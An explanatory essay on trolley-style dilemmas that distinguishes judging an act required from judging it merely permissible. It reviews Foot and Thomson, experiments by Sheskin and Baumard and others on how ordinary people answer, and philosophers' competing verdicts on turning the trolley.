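# Required or merely permissible: what trolley-style dilemmas show about judgments of welfare maximisation

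## What "required", "permissible" and "forbidden" mean, and the trolley cases

The trolley problem is a family of imagined cases in which a person can save several people only by doing something that kills someone else. Philosophers have argued over these cases since the late 1960s. Psychologists, who call them sacrificial dilemmas, have used them since the early 2000s to study how ordinary people make moral judgments. In the best-known version, the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If the bystander does nothing, the five will die.

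A person can consistently think that the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. When experimenters ask about each judgment, most people call turning acceptable and fewer call it required. Yet much of the psychological literature treats the judgment that turning is permissible as if it also settled whether turning is required. The difference matters for utilitarianism, the theory that one must always do what maximises welfare (the total well-being of everyone affected, with each person counted equally). Utilitarianism implies that the bystander must turn the trolley, so anyone who thinks turning is merely permissible disagrees with it about the case that psychologists most often treat as favourable to it.

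### The moral categories

An act is *required*, or obligatory, if it would be wrong not to do it. It is *forbidden*, or impermissible, if it would be wrong to do it, and *permissible*, or acceptable, if it would not be wrong to do it. An act is *merely permissible*, or optional, if it is permissible both to do it and not to do it.

These categories are interdefinable. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, usually takes "obligatory" as basic and builds the rest from it. In the scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, with O(a) for "a is obligatory":

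- a is permissible = not O(not a)
- a is forbidden = O(not a)
- a is merely permissible = neither O(a) nor O(not a)

Versions of this scheme go back to William of Ockham, and Leibniz stated it explicitly. It follows from the definition of "permissible" that an act is obligatory exactly when not doing it is not permissible. So "the bystander must turn the trolley" means the same as "it is not permissible for the bystander to leave the trolley alone". Saying only that the bystander may turn it leaves open whether leaving it alone is also permissible.

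With only two options, turning and leaving, that gives three possible views.

| View | Turning is | Leaving is | "Is it acceptable to turn?" | "Is it required to turn?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only turning is permissible (strict utilitarian pattern) | required | forbidden | yes | yes |
| Both are permissible (moral minimalism) | merely permissible | merely permissible | yes | no |
| Only leaving is permissible (strict deontological pattern) | forbidden | required | no | no |

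In the fourth column, people who think that turning is required and people who think it optional both answer yes to "Is it acceptable to turn?", so the question cannot distinguish them. If 80 people out of 100 say yes, anywhere from none to all 80 of them could think that the bystander must turn the trolley. The 20 who say no think that turning is forbidden, which is incompatible with utilitarianism. Answers to the acceptability question can therefore show that someone rejects the utilitarian verdict on the case, but not that someone accepts it.

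The table leaves out a fourth view, that both options are forbidden and the bystander will do wrong whichever they choose. Deontic logicians usually rule this out by assuming that obligations never conflict. The threefold division depends on that assumption, which some philosophers reject. A participant who holds this fourth view will presumably say that turning is not acceptable.

A merely permissible act can still be better than the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers have regularly mislabelled such acts as "a matter of indifference". Someone may think that turning the trolley is much better than not turning it, even admirable, and still think that a bystander who cannot bring himself to do it has done nothing wrong. Buying dinner for a friend who lent you a car is likewise optional without being neutral.

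### What utilitarianism implies

Utilitarianism classifies acts by the total welfare that results from them. An act is permissible if no alternative would result in more welfare, required if every alternative would result in less, and forbidden if some alternative would result in more. Suppose that the people on the tracks are strangers with similar lives ahead of them, so that counting deaths is a fair way to compare total welfare.

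With five people on the main track and one on the side track, one person dies if the bystander turns the trolley and five die if they don't. Turning it results in higher total welfare, so under welfare maximisation turning is required and not turning is forbidden. On this view, a bystander who lets the trolley run on acts wrongly, even if they do so out of horror at the thought of killing somebody.

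With one person on each track, the totals are equal, so turning the trolley and leaving it alone are both permissible. A utilitarian would not object to a bystander who diverts the trolley from one stranger to another for no particular reason. With five people on the main track and nobody on the side track, turning is required again.

Almost any moral outlook would have the bystander save five people when this harms nobody. When saving the five means killing one, utilitarianism requires the bystander to turn the trolley, while some other views make turning optional. When one person will die either way, utilitarianism permits turning, which conflicts with the common thought that you need a good reason to kill someone. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, treat requiring the best act and allowing any act tied for best as standard parts of the theory. They trace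 both to John Stuart Mill's formula that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". They also concede that a utilitarian could add a tie-breaker for equal cases and still require the best act in unequal ones, so the requirement is the more secure test.

Mill's phrase "in proportion" can suggest something weaker than a requirement. Scalar utilitarianism is the view that acts are better or worse by the welfare they produce, with no further claim that the best one is required. On this view, turning the trolley is better than not turning it by four lives, but a person can decline to call turning required without contradicting the theory.

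### Where the cases come from

The original trolley case comes from Philippa Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who threaten to kill five hostages unless the court produces a culprit. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both the driver and the judge can save five people by killing one, yet the two choices seem very different, and Foot wanted to know why.

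Foot uses strong verbs. She writes that we say "without hesitation" that the driver "should steer for the less occupied track", and later that the driver "must" steer for it, while the judge "may not" kill. She distinguished negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them, and held that negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody either way, so two negative duties conflict and the driver should do the least injury possible. The judge would be injuring someone in order to bring aid, so a negative duty conflicts with a positive one. This reasoning is not utilitarian, so a person can think the driver is required to turn without being a utilitarian. The label "strict utilitarian pattern" in the table describes a pair of answers, not the reasons for them.

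The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name and changed the wording of Foot's claim. In her 1976 article, *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, Thomson called the driver Edward and reported Foot as holding that it is "permissible" for him to turn the trolley (quoted in a Harvard course handout, *Case Study 2*, 2007). That is accurate, because whatever one must do one also may do, but it leaves out the part of Foot's claim about leaving the trolley alone.

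In another case from the same article, the driver has died of shock and a passenger, Frank, can turn the trolley. Lillehammer, tracing the history in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, notes that the article also included the footbridge case. George stands on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large man into its path. Thomson's puzzle, as given in a set of study questions from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), is why Edward and Frank "may" turn their trolleys when George "must let his five die".

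Nine years later, Thomson (1985) introduced the now familiar bystander in *The Trolley Problem*. Someone out for a stroll sees that the driver has fainted and that there is a switch within reach. Thomson changed the agent to challenge Foot. A driver who does nothing kills five people by driving into them, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, as Foot's account suggests, then the bystander may not turn the trolley. Thomson thought that the bystander may, and concluded that the account was wrong.

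Thomson distinguishes "may" from "must" in that article. She asks whether it is "morally permissible" for the driver to turn the trolley, and reports that everyone who has heard the case says yes. Some of them say that morality also requires it, while others deny this and feel uneasy about turning at all. She adds that a requirement may seem even less clear for the bystander than for the driver. She also considers a principle on which the driver "ought to, and hence permissibly may" turn the trolley. This infers "may" from "ought", and nothing in the article supports the reverse inference. When she asked whether it would be permissible to push the man in the footbridge case, everybody said no.

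Thomson's article also gives an argument for separating "worse" from "forbidden". Suppose a surgeon has poisoned five patients for their money, repents, and can now save them only by cutting up a healthy sixth person for organs. If the surgeon does nothing, he will have killed five people, and killing five is worse than killing one. Yet he may not operate. On this argument, ranking acts from better to worse does not settle which ones are permitted. A utilitarian who thinks the best act is always required has to deny that. Philosophers still disagree about the right verdict even for the bystander.

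### The questions that psychologists asked

Joshua Greene and colleagues brought the cases into neuroscience in 2001, with a study in which volunteers read dilemmas on a screen while lying in a brain scanner (Harvard Gazette, 2007). For the trolley, the volunteers judged whether it was "appropriate for you to hit the switch" to avoid the five deaths. This version put the participant at the wheel, so it is closer to Foot's driver than to Thomson's bystander.

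Sheskin and Baumard collected the wording of this and several later experiments. John Mikhail asked, "Is it permissible to push the button?" Côté and colleagues offered a choice between "Yes, it is appropriate" and "No, it is not appropriate". Tania Lombrozo asked whether it was "morally permissible" for a character called David to switch the train to the side track, and whether he should be punished for failing to switch it. The punishment question is closer to asking whether switching is required, but someone could think David wrong not to switch and still not want him punished. The published paper did not report the answers to that question.

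Other researchers have asked whether an act is "acceptable" or "forbidden", whether a character "should" act and, rarely, whether a choice is "obligatory", according to *Moral Judgments* (Malle 2020), a review of the psychology of moral judgment. Some experimenters ask participants whether they *would* perform the act, which is a question about their own conduct and produces different patterns of answers.

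"Appropriate" is hard to classify. Sheskin and Baumard count it among the questions about acceptability, while Malle groups it with "should" as a prescriptive word. Both readings are natural: an appropriate tie for a funeral is one of many that would do, while "the appropriate response" suggests that there is only one. So we cannot be sure which question Greene's participants thought they were answering, and different participants may have answered different ones. Even the equivalences of deontic logic may not hold for ordinary speakers. Malle cites survey research in which people do not treat "not forbidden" and "permitted" as the same thing, and remarks that psychologists have rarely examined the separate characteristics of these categories.

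So few people noticed the gap for so long partly because the cases were never meant to test utilitarianism. Guy Kahane (2015) points out in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that they began as a puzzle among deontologists, philosophers who hold that duties and rights limit what we may do for the sake of good results. Foot and Thomson assumed that utilitarianism was false and wanted to know why killing one to save five is allowed in one case and not in another. "May" is the right word for that purpose, since the puzzle is about the limits of what is permitted.

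Psychologists took over the contrast along with the cases. Greene (2016) describes psychology's task as explaining why people tend to approve of trading one life for several in some cases but not in others. Asking whether the trade is acceptable is enough to measure that contrast. If most people say yes to the switch and no to the footbridge, that difference needs explaining whether they mean that turning the trolley is required or only permissible. Joshua Greene's website, in *How do we decide what's right or wrong?*, now uses Thomson's terms and presents the switch case as a question about what is "morally permissible".

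Researchers mistakenly began to classify every "acceptable" response as a "utilitarian judgment". Kahane argues that they could do this because they equated deontology with absolute prohibitions. On that view, anyone who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley has abandoned deontology for utilitarianism. But ordinary morality has always allowed a rule against harm to give way when enough lives are at stake, and it has never required people to maximise total welfare. Bartels (2008), for example, remarks that an exclusive focus on utilitarian considerations would make both flipping the switch and pushing the man "acceptable", but leaves out the stronger claim that it would make both compulsory.

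## Turning the trolley from five people to one: acceptable to most, required to a minority

To find out whether people think the bystander must turn the trolley, Sheskin and Baumard told everyone the same story and changed one word in the question. In their version of the switch case, the trolley is heading for five workmen on the right-hand branch of a fork, one workman is on the left-hand branch, and a man called John is deciding whether to send the trolley left. Half the participants had to say whether it is "morally acceptable" for John to throw the switch, and the other half whether it is "morally required". They could answer only yes or no.

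Of the people who got the "acceptable" question, 70% said yes. Of the people who got the "required" question, 36% did.

Sheskin and Baumard ran four more studies with small changes to the story. Each of the five studies had 100 participants in the United States, who signed up through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Survey software randomly assigned each person to one of two versions, so about 50 people answered each question. Each person took part in only one study and answered only one question, and the researchers excluded nobody's answers from the analysis. The table gives the share of yes answers. Where a cell has two figures, the researchers asked the same question in two studies, with different people in each.

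| The trolley is heading for | John can send it towards | Question about throwing the switch | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| five people | one person | acceptable? | 70%, 72% |
| five people | one person | required? | 36%, 36% |
| five people | nobody | required? | 92% |
| one person | one person | acceptable? | 28%, 22% |
| one painting | one painting | acceptable? | 60% |
| one person | five people | acceptable? | 18% |
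| one person | five people | required? | 14% |

### The empty track

People might have answered "not required" for reasons that have little to do with the workman on the left. Moral nihilists, in Sheskin and Baumard's sense, think that no act is morally required, so they would give that answer about any act. Others may find "required" too strong a word for a stranger's choices. If either attitude explained the 36%, people should be just as reluctant to say "required" when the rescue harms no one.

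When Sheskin and Baumard's scenario had no one on the left-hand branch, 92% of participants said that John was required to throw the switch, compared with 36% in the half of the study where one person was on that branch. Participants were willing to call an act required when it saved five people without harming anyone.

But when the branch is empty, John no longer has to kill anyone, and the rescue leaves nobody worse off. To separate these changes, we need a case in which somebody loses out but the rescuer doesn't kill him, such as a lifeboat that can reach either five swimmers or one. Kelman and Kreps studied such cases alongside the usual trolley cases in *Playing with Trolleys* (2014). They report that people find it plainly permissible, and often desirable, to save the larger number, but "rarely completely mandatory". They say much the same about the switch case. So people may be reluctant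 to call a rescue required simply because it leaves someone worse off than he would otherwise have been, even if the rescuer kills nobody. This agrees with Sheskin and Baumard's own description of their result, that people do not think it required to maximise welfare "at the expense of a minority".

### One life for another

Sheskin and Baumard also put one workman on each branch. Only 28% of participants thought it acceptable for John to switch the trolley from one man to the other, and 22% did when the researchers repeated the question. In the same study, 72% accepted turning it from five people to one. The two stories differ only in how many people are on the right, so participants clearly cared about the number of lives. Kelman and Kreps found this too. Their respondents rejected the philosopher John Taurek's claim that the number of victims is irrelevant.

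Sheskin and Baumard count the low figures for the equal case as a further departure from utilitarianism. This result deserves much less weight than the one for "required", both because a utilitarian can adopt a tie-breaker and because a small harm can break an exact tie. If throwing the switch would give John nightmares or expose him to a trial, turning the trolley produces slightly less welfare than leaving it, and a utilitarian should say that it is wrong. The story doesn't mention such harms, but participants are not told to ignore them. Harms this small could not outweigh a net gain of four lives.

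A general dislike of pointless interference can't fully explain why people object to switching the trolley when it brings no benefit. When Sheskin and Baumard replaced the two workmen with two paintings that had fallen out of a delivery to a local museum, 60% thought it acceptable for John to switch the trolley, against 22% for the workmen. This dislike may well be part of the explanation, since 40% objected even with the paintings.

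A further problem with this control is that both paintings were on their way to a local museum, apparently the same one, so the same owner probably bears the loss whichever painting the trolley hits, whereas with the workmen John saves one man at the expense of another. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2013), in *Your Money or Your Life*, raise this problem about an earlier experiment with teacups. In it, 92% of participants allowed a child to smash one cup to save five, but all the cups belonged to the child's mother. Participants may have treated the paintings differently from the workmen because the paintings were only objects, or because nobody in particular gained or lost by the swap. A case with two rucksacks belonging to different people would help to separate these explanations.

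Gold and colleagues recruited 546 volunteers online, most of them British, and asked each about one version of the story. In the switch version, Peter can pull a lever to divert a coal trolley in a mine. The share who said that pulling the lever was *not* morally wrong was 85% when the miners faced death, 86% for the loss of their legs, 89% for broken legs, 83% for severe bruising, and 92% when the trolley threatened only rucksacks containing phones and laptops, five on one track and one on the other. These differences were not significant. In the footbridge version, where Peter pushes a man or a rucksack off a bridge, the figures were 18%, 23%, 28%, 14% and 70%, in the same order.

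Sheskin and Baumard, however, cite Kelman and Kreps for the finding that people are less willing to sacrifice for the greater good when lives are at stake than when injuries or property are. The two sets of results may be compatible. When pulling the lever would harm one person instead of five, nearly everybody in Gold's experiment accepted it even for deaths, so the figure had little room to rise for milder harms. The kind of harm made a large difference when people had to push, and also when there was no net gain, as with Sheskin and Baumard's workmen and paintings.

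Gold and colleagues also asked whether Peter *should* pull the lever. When the harm was death, 80% said yes, close to the 85% who said it was not wrong and far above the 36% who called it "required" in Sheskin and Baumard's study. The two studies used different participants and stories, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But some people may have said "should" because they thought pulling the lever was the better choice, without thinking it was required.

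### How many people think that turning is optional

Each person in Sheskin and Baumard's study answered a single question, so nobody said both that turning the trolley is acceptable and that it is not required. The data therefore don't show that most people are moral minimalists. Sheskin and Baumard make it sound that way in their abstract, where they write that people do not think maximising welfare is required, and that "they think it is merely acceptable, in some circumstances".

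The share of people who think turning the trolley is optional has to be inferred. If everyone who says "required" would also say "acceptable", as they should to be consistent, then the 70% who find turning acceptable include the 36% who find it required. That leaves 34% who think it optional and 30% who think it forbidden. No view has a majority, and the 64% who deny that John must turn the trolley are split almost evenly between those who think he may do either and those who think he must not turn it.

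If some people would inconsistently call turning required but not acceptable, the share who think turning is optional would be larger. For that share to be a majority, though, nearly half of the people who said "required" would have to be inconsistent in this way. Sheskin and Baumard are therefore right that most people reject the utilitarian verdict on this case, but their evidence doesn't support the further claim that most people think turning is merely acceptable.

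The statistical support for the claim that most people reject the utilitarian verdict depends on the choice of test. Sheskin and Baumard tested each percentage against an even split and report a p-value of .032 for the 36%. With 50 people in the group, 36% is 18 people, and .032 is the probability of getting 18 or fewer heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin. This is a one-sided test, which counts only surprisingly low numbers. The more usual two-sided test also counts surprisingly high ones and gives .065, which misses the conventional cut-off of .05.

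The other p-values in the paper also match one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, the reported .003 for 70% acceptable becomes .007, which makes no practical difference. For the paintings, .101 becomes .20, so the 60% is quite compatible with an even split. Sheskin and Baumard themselves call people "ambivalent" about the paintings.

One study with 50 people in the group would leave it in doubt whether a majority denies that turning is required. But Sheskin and Baumard asked the same question in the study with the empty track, using new participants from the same source, and got 36% again. Together, the two groups gave 36 yes answers out of 100, which lowers the two-sided p-value to .007. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 46%. The evidence for a difference between "acceptable" and "required" is stronger still, with a p-value of about .001 on either kind of test in the original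 study alone.

### Careless answers

In the last study, which they added in 2016, Sheskin and Baumard reversed the numbers, so the trolley is heading for one workman and John can turn it towards five. Of the participants, 14% said he is required to do so, and 18% said it is acceptable. It is hard to think of a moral outlook that requires John to kill five people to save one, so most of these participants probably misread the story or weren't paying attention. The familiar version has five people in the trolley's path, and someone skimming could easily assume this one did too.

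For comparison, Gold and colleagues report an experiment by John Mikhail in which the trolley threatened five million dollars' worth of railway equipment and a bystander could save it by diverting the trolley onto a man. None of Mikhail's participants judged that permissible. People can answer unanimously when the harm plainly outweighs the benefit, which makes it more likely that the yes answers in the reversed case are mistakes.

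We can estimate how much such mistakes matter. Suppose that some participants click at random, so that half of them say yes, and that everyone else answers sincerely. If no sincere person thinks John is required to turn the trolley onto five, then 14% yes answers imply that 28% of participants were clicking at random. Applying the same rate to the original study, and solving for what the sincere participants think:

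- required: (36% − 14%) ÷ 72% = 31%
- acceptable: (70% − 14%) ÷ 72% = 78%

This would make 31% of the sincere participants strict utilitarians about the case and 47% minimalists, while 22% would think turning is forbidden. If we instead use the study with the empty track, where only 8% gave the strange answer, the share clicking at random is 16% and the share of minimalists is about 40%. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the 14% is only seven people and some who gave the strange answer may have misread the story rather than clicked at random. But random answers pull every percentage towards 50, which makes "acceptable" and "required" look closer together than they are, so the true share of minimalists is more likely to be above 34% than below it.

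Researchers can reduce the noise by excluding people who fail a check. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Judgments in Russian Culture*, dropped anyone who thought it permissible to kill five people, or let them die, when there was an alternative that harmed no one. Sheskin and Baumard kept everybody so that they could not choose exclusions that happened to favour their hypothesis. If they had chosen a check in advance, they could have reduced the noise and still avoided that risk.

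### Both questions in one sample

Apparently nobody has directly repeated Sheskin and Baumard's five studies. The closest independent check is Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello's earlier paper, *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*. In November 2006, they gave 62 law students at an Italian university both the switch case and the footbridge case. For each case, they asked every student whether it was "morally obligatory" for a passer-by to act and then whether it was "morally acceptable".

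In the switch case, 15 students (24%) called pulling the lever obligatory and 54 (87%) called it acceptable. Even if all 15 were among the 54, at least 39 students (63%) called it acceptable without calling it obligatory. So minimalism has a majority in this sample, whether or not the students answered consistently. No student gave the utilitarian answer that pulling the lever and pushing the man are both obligatory.

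Several things may explain why the Italians were so much more minimalist than the Americans. The Italian sample is small, and law students may be unusually used to distinguishing what one must do from what one may do. The question format probably matters too. The Italians answered "obligatory" and "acceptable" one after the other, and someone who has just denied that the passer-by must pull the lever may want to add that pulling it is acceptable. People in different countries also differ in how readily they call things obligatory. Arutyunova and colleagues asked 303 Russian speakers to rate acts and omissions on a seven-point scale, with "forbidden" at 1, "permissible" at 4 and "obligatory" at 7. The Russian speakers chose "obligatory" significantly less often than the English speakers who had earlier rated the same cases.

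The order of the cases also mattered. Of the 35 students to whom Lanteri and colleagues gave the switch case first, 34% said pulling the lever was "obligatory" and 94% said it was "acceptable". Among the 27 who read the footbridge case first, the figures were 11% and 78%. This second group was also about twice as likely to say that pulling the lever is *intentionally* killing the one person (59% against 29%). Similarly, when Kelman and Kreps presented the two cases together, answers moved towards the view that both sacrifices are impermissible, because the intuition in favour of turning the trolley is weaker than the intuition against pushing the man off the footbridge.

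Sheskin and Baumard asked each person only one question to avoid order effects, so they couldn't observe anyone's combination of answers. In Lanteri's experiment, order had little effect on the size of the middle group. At least 60% of students thought pulling the lever acceptable but not obligatory when the switch case came first, and at least 67% did when the footbridge case came first. The totals suggest that thinking about the footbridge moved some students from "obligatory" to "optional" and others from "optional" to "forbidden". An independent team led by Edward Royzman also found many minimalists when it asked each person about both permission and requirement in other dilemmas.

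### Killing five and letting five die

Sheskin and Baumard ran the reversed case to contrast acts with omissions, not to measure carelessness. In the original story, five people die and one lives if John does nothing. In the reversed story, the same happens if he throws the switch. Because the outcomes are identical, the two choices are equivalent under any theory based only on outcomes. Participants judged them differently. In the original story, 64% denied that John is required to prevent the five deaths, while in the reversed story, 82% denied that it is acceptable for him to cause them.

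Sheskin and Baumard say of the first of these results that participants "reported" that it is acceptable to allow five people to die. Participants could not have reported this, because no question mentioned leaving the trolley alone. Sheskin and Baumard inferred it from "not required". The inference is sound in deontic logic, but ordinary speakers may not follow it. Someone could say that John is not required to kill a man and still hesitate to agree with the sentence "It is morally acceptable for John to let the five die". An additional version of the study that included that sentence would have settled the matter with little extra work.

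Lanteri's students provide more direct evidence for the contrast. About three quarters of them said that intentionally killing someone and letting someone die differ in moral responsibility, and 58% of all the students said that killing is morally worse. In the switch case, 85% said that a passer-by who leaves the lever alone is not intentionally killing the five.

However, acts are not judged equally harshly in every case. Arutyunova and colleagues compared six pairs of stories that used the same words and differed only in whether the harm came from an act or an omission. Russian participants rated the act as worse in four pairs. In the other two, including one labelled "Switch", the difference was only about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale and was not significant. Among English speakers, the "Switch" difference was significant but by far the smallest of the six. The large difference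 between Sheskin and Baumard's two stories may therefore be partly due to how bizarre the reversed case is, since John has to go out of his way to make things worse.

### Two explanations

Sheskin and Baumard offer two explanations for why people would accept a sacrifice but not require it, and would reject an even trade. Both start from the evolution of moral judgment.

One theory is that morality is about fairness. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) argues that our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners in joint activities such as hunting. People avoided partners who took more than their share and exploited partners who gave too much. Natural selection therefore favoured people who treated others impartially and shared the costs and benefits of cooperation equally. On this theory, duties to help others have limits. You may have a duty to give a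 beggar a few coins, but not half your wealth, however much good it would do him.

In the trolley case, the theory allows John to maximise welfare as long as he treats nobody unfairly. The workmen are all on the tracks and in similar danger, so he may choose the smaller loss. A man on a footbridge is safe, and pushing him would force him into a worse position. When the left-hand branch is empty, the rescue leaves nobody worse off, so John must carry it out.

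The other explanation is that people are trying to avoid condemnation. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of Morality*, suggest that conscience works partly as a defence against punishment by third parties, meaning outsiders who take sides in a dispute. In a later review, DeScioli (2016) explains why third parties would judge acts rather than intended consequences. When two people quarrel, the onlookers want to end up on the same side as each other, because fighting among themselves is harmful. They could all back the more powerful person, or each could back his own friends. Moral judgment lets them instead side against whoever did the forbidden thing. If this is right, we would expect people to be wary of doing recognisable harm to anyone, even for a good result. John risks much more condemnation if he throws the switch and kills a man than if he stands still.

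Sheskin and Baumard say that both explanations account for all of their cases. I think each has trouble with at least one.

If the six workmen don't yet know which branch each of them will be on, and every arrangement is equally likely, each man has a five in six chance of dying if John leaves the trolley alone and a one in six chance if he turns it. All six would want him to turn it. The fairness explanation, which bases morality on mutual advantage, should therefore make turning *required*, not just permitted, but most people say it isn't required. Sheskin and Baumard use very similar reasoning about governments that refuse to pay ransoms. They suggest that people may accept the deaths of some hostages because everybody has the same chance of being taken hostage and the policy is best for all.

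Alternatively, suppose that the men bargain knowing their actual positions. The man on the left is safe unless John acts, so he would never agree to turning the trolley. That explains why people reject an even trade and why they require the rescue when the left-hand branch is empty, but not why about 70% accept turning the trolley from five people to one. The fairness theory needs a principled account of when people imagine the men bargaining before they know their positions and when after. The observation that the workmen are all "in an equally dangerous situation" is only the beginning of such an account.

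The condemnation explanation has the opposite problem. It accounts well for the even trade, since throwing the switch is a harmful act and doing nothing is not. But throwing the switch is the same act when there are five people on the right, and most people accept it then. If onlookers judge acts rather than consequences, it is unclear why four extra lives make so much difference, or why 92% say that John must throw the switch when the left-hand branch is empty, since by doing nothing he only fails to act. Sheskin and Baumard half acknowledge the difficulty. They remark that psychologists have spent a lot of effort explaining why people forbid pushing the man off the footbridge, when people normally forbid killing and the surprising judgment is that John may kill someone.

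### A test between them

Sheskin and Baumard suggest looking at harm to people who can't be identified in advance. Suppose John makes a choice that will certainly kill one person, and a lottery then decides who. If the fairness explanation is right, people should have no special aversion to this choice, because the lottery gives everyone the same chance. On at least one version of the condemnation explanation, they should still be averse to it, because once the lottery has picked Sally, onlookers can blame John for her death.

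An experimenter could test this with two versions of the existing story. In one, a single workman is on the left-hand branch. In the other, a lottery sends one man from a large crew there after John throws the switch. To address the puzzle about optional acts, the experiment would need to ask whether throwing the switch is required as well as whether it is acceptable. If people's answers shifted from "acceptable" to "required" when a lottery picked the victim, that would be good evidence for the fairness explanation.

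Kelman and Kreps found that people's willingness to permit turning the trolley is sensitive to whether it would harm relatives or identifiable people. The effect of identifiability is roughly what Baumard and colleagues' fairness explanation would lead us to expect, though it could also come from greater sympathy for a person one can picture. The effect of kinship is difficult for both their explanation and DeScioli's. Baumard and colleagues distinguish morality, which is impartial, from the favouritism we show to our children and friends, and DeScioli's theory depends on onlookers setting aside who the people involved are, so on neither theory should kinship affect whether turning the trolley is permissible.

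Later researchers have mostly developed the fairness idea and have moved away from trolleys. André (2022), in *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, models two people who each weigh the immediate gain from an interaction against its long-term effect on their reputation. In equilibrium, they divide things in a way that maximises a version of the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement. The model assumes that people bargain from their actual positions, and the man on the left-hand branch would gain nothing by agreeing to turn the trolley.

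The experimental evidence for contractualism, the view that morality consists of rules people would agree to, is mixed. Le Pargneux (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments with 2,764 participants and real money, and reports that both the choices and the moral judgments were consistent with contractualism and difficult to explain by consequences or duties. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, described two situations along with the outcome that rational bargainers would reach. Over 80% of participants considered that outcome immoral in one situation, and a plurality did in the other. So people don't always approve of what would be to everyone's advantage. Anyone who claims that they approve of turning the trolley *because* it is to everyone's advantage has to explain why people accept that reason in some cases and not in others.

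## Must, may or must not: philosophers on turning the trolley

Philosophers give the same three answers to the switch case as Sheskin and Baumard's participants, 36% of whom said that John is required to throw the switch. Most non-consequentialists, who deny that it is always right to do whatever has the best results, think that the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), Frowe argues that he must turn it. Thomson argued in 1985 that turning it was optional, but by 2008 she had come to think that he must not turn it.

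The participants only had to say yes or no, whereas the philosophers give reasons, which lead to different verdicts on other cases. For example, it may matter whether the bystander could have sacrificed himself instead, or whether the trolley threatens five people or five hundred.

### Why turning might be optional

Thomson's 1985 defence of turning the trolley starts from rights. Other things being equal, killing someone infringes his right to life, and she doesn't think that saving a larger number of people is enough to justify it. A surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others, even though four more people would survive. So if the bystander may turn the trolley, something more than the four extra survivors must justify it.

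Thomson answers that the trolley already threatens people and will kill someone whatever the bystander does, so he only makes an existing threat fall on fewer of them. He does so by steering the trolley onto a side track, which would wrong nobody if the workman there somehow escaped, whereas pushing a man off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson calls the bystander's permission a "distributive exemption" and tests it with two hospital cases. The staff may not stop a ceiling from falling on five patients by using a machine that will release lethal fumes into another patient's room, but if lethal fumes are already drifting towards the five from the building next door, they may divert them towards the one.

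Thomson returns to the workman's right to life to explain why the bystander doesn't have to turn the trolley. She thinks that turning it infringes this right, even with five lives at stake. Anyone who replies that the workman loses the right once the five need saving must explain why the surgeon's healthy patient keeps his. Saying that workmen accept the risks of the job doesn't help either, since turning the trolley seems just as permissible if all six people are children. The workman never offered his life; in Thomson's words, "the bystander volunteered it for him". She concludes that the bystander permissibly wrongs the workman, and that this would explain why people feel uneasy about turning the trolley and deny that morality requires it.

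Her account faces two objections. First, Thomson admits that it isn't clear to her why redirecting burdens, and nothing else, should be exempt. Without the exemption, the workman's right may simply forbid the bystander to turn the trolley. Second, an act can wrong somebody without being optional. If you have promised to meet a friend and you pass a drowning child on the way, you must save the child even though you break your promise. If saving five lives justifies wronging the workman, anyone who thinks turning the trolley is optional has to explain why saving them doesn't also require it.

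### Why turning might be forbidden

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson added a third track. The bystander can do nothing and let the five die, turn the trolley to the right and kill the workman, or turn it to the left, where he himself is standing, and be killed. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, and Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reconstruct the argument she built on this case.

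1. If someone wants to do a good deed and can pay the cost himself, then, other things being equal, he may do it only if he pays the cost himself.
2. So a bystander with three options may not turn the trolley onto the workman.
3. He doesn't have to turn it onto himself either, because morality doesn't require so large a sacrifice.
4. So he may let the five die.
5. Now take the ordinary case, in which the bystander can only turn the trolley onto the workman or leave it alone. If he wouldn't have turned it onto himself, he can't "decently regard himself as entitled to make someone else pay".
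6. If he would have turned it onto himself, he still can't assume that the workman is equally generous. The workman may refuse to die for the five, and is entitled to.
7. So whatever the bystander would have done with a third track, he may not turn the trolley onto the workman.

If this is right, the trolley problem as Thomson had come to define it disappears. We no longer need to explain why a bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man off the footbridge, because he may do neither. We can also return to Foot's original explanation, on which someone may kill one person when he would otherwise kill five, but not when he would otherwise only let five die.

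In 2008, Thomson treats turning the trolley as forbidden for the bystander but required for the driver. She compares the driver to a motorist whose brakes fail as he approaches five people in the street. If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel, he runs the five down and can't claim that he merely let them die. She thinks the driver would even have to turn the trolley onto himself if he could. On her view, the correct answer for a participant placed at the controls, as Greene's were, is the opposite of the correct answer for one placed beside the track.

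### Replies to Thomson

Shaver objects to inferring what the bystander may do from what he can decently think about himself. Suppose you could save five people by blackening your own toenail, and you refuse. You then can't decently regard yourself as entitled to blacken somebody else's toenail to save them. But if that is the only way left to save the five, you are required to do it, not just permitted. Or suppose a president who dodged the draft as a young man now has to decide whether to introduce one. It may be indecent of him to send others where he refused to go, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the arguments for and against drafts, not on his past.

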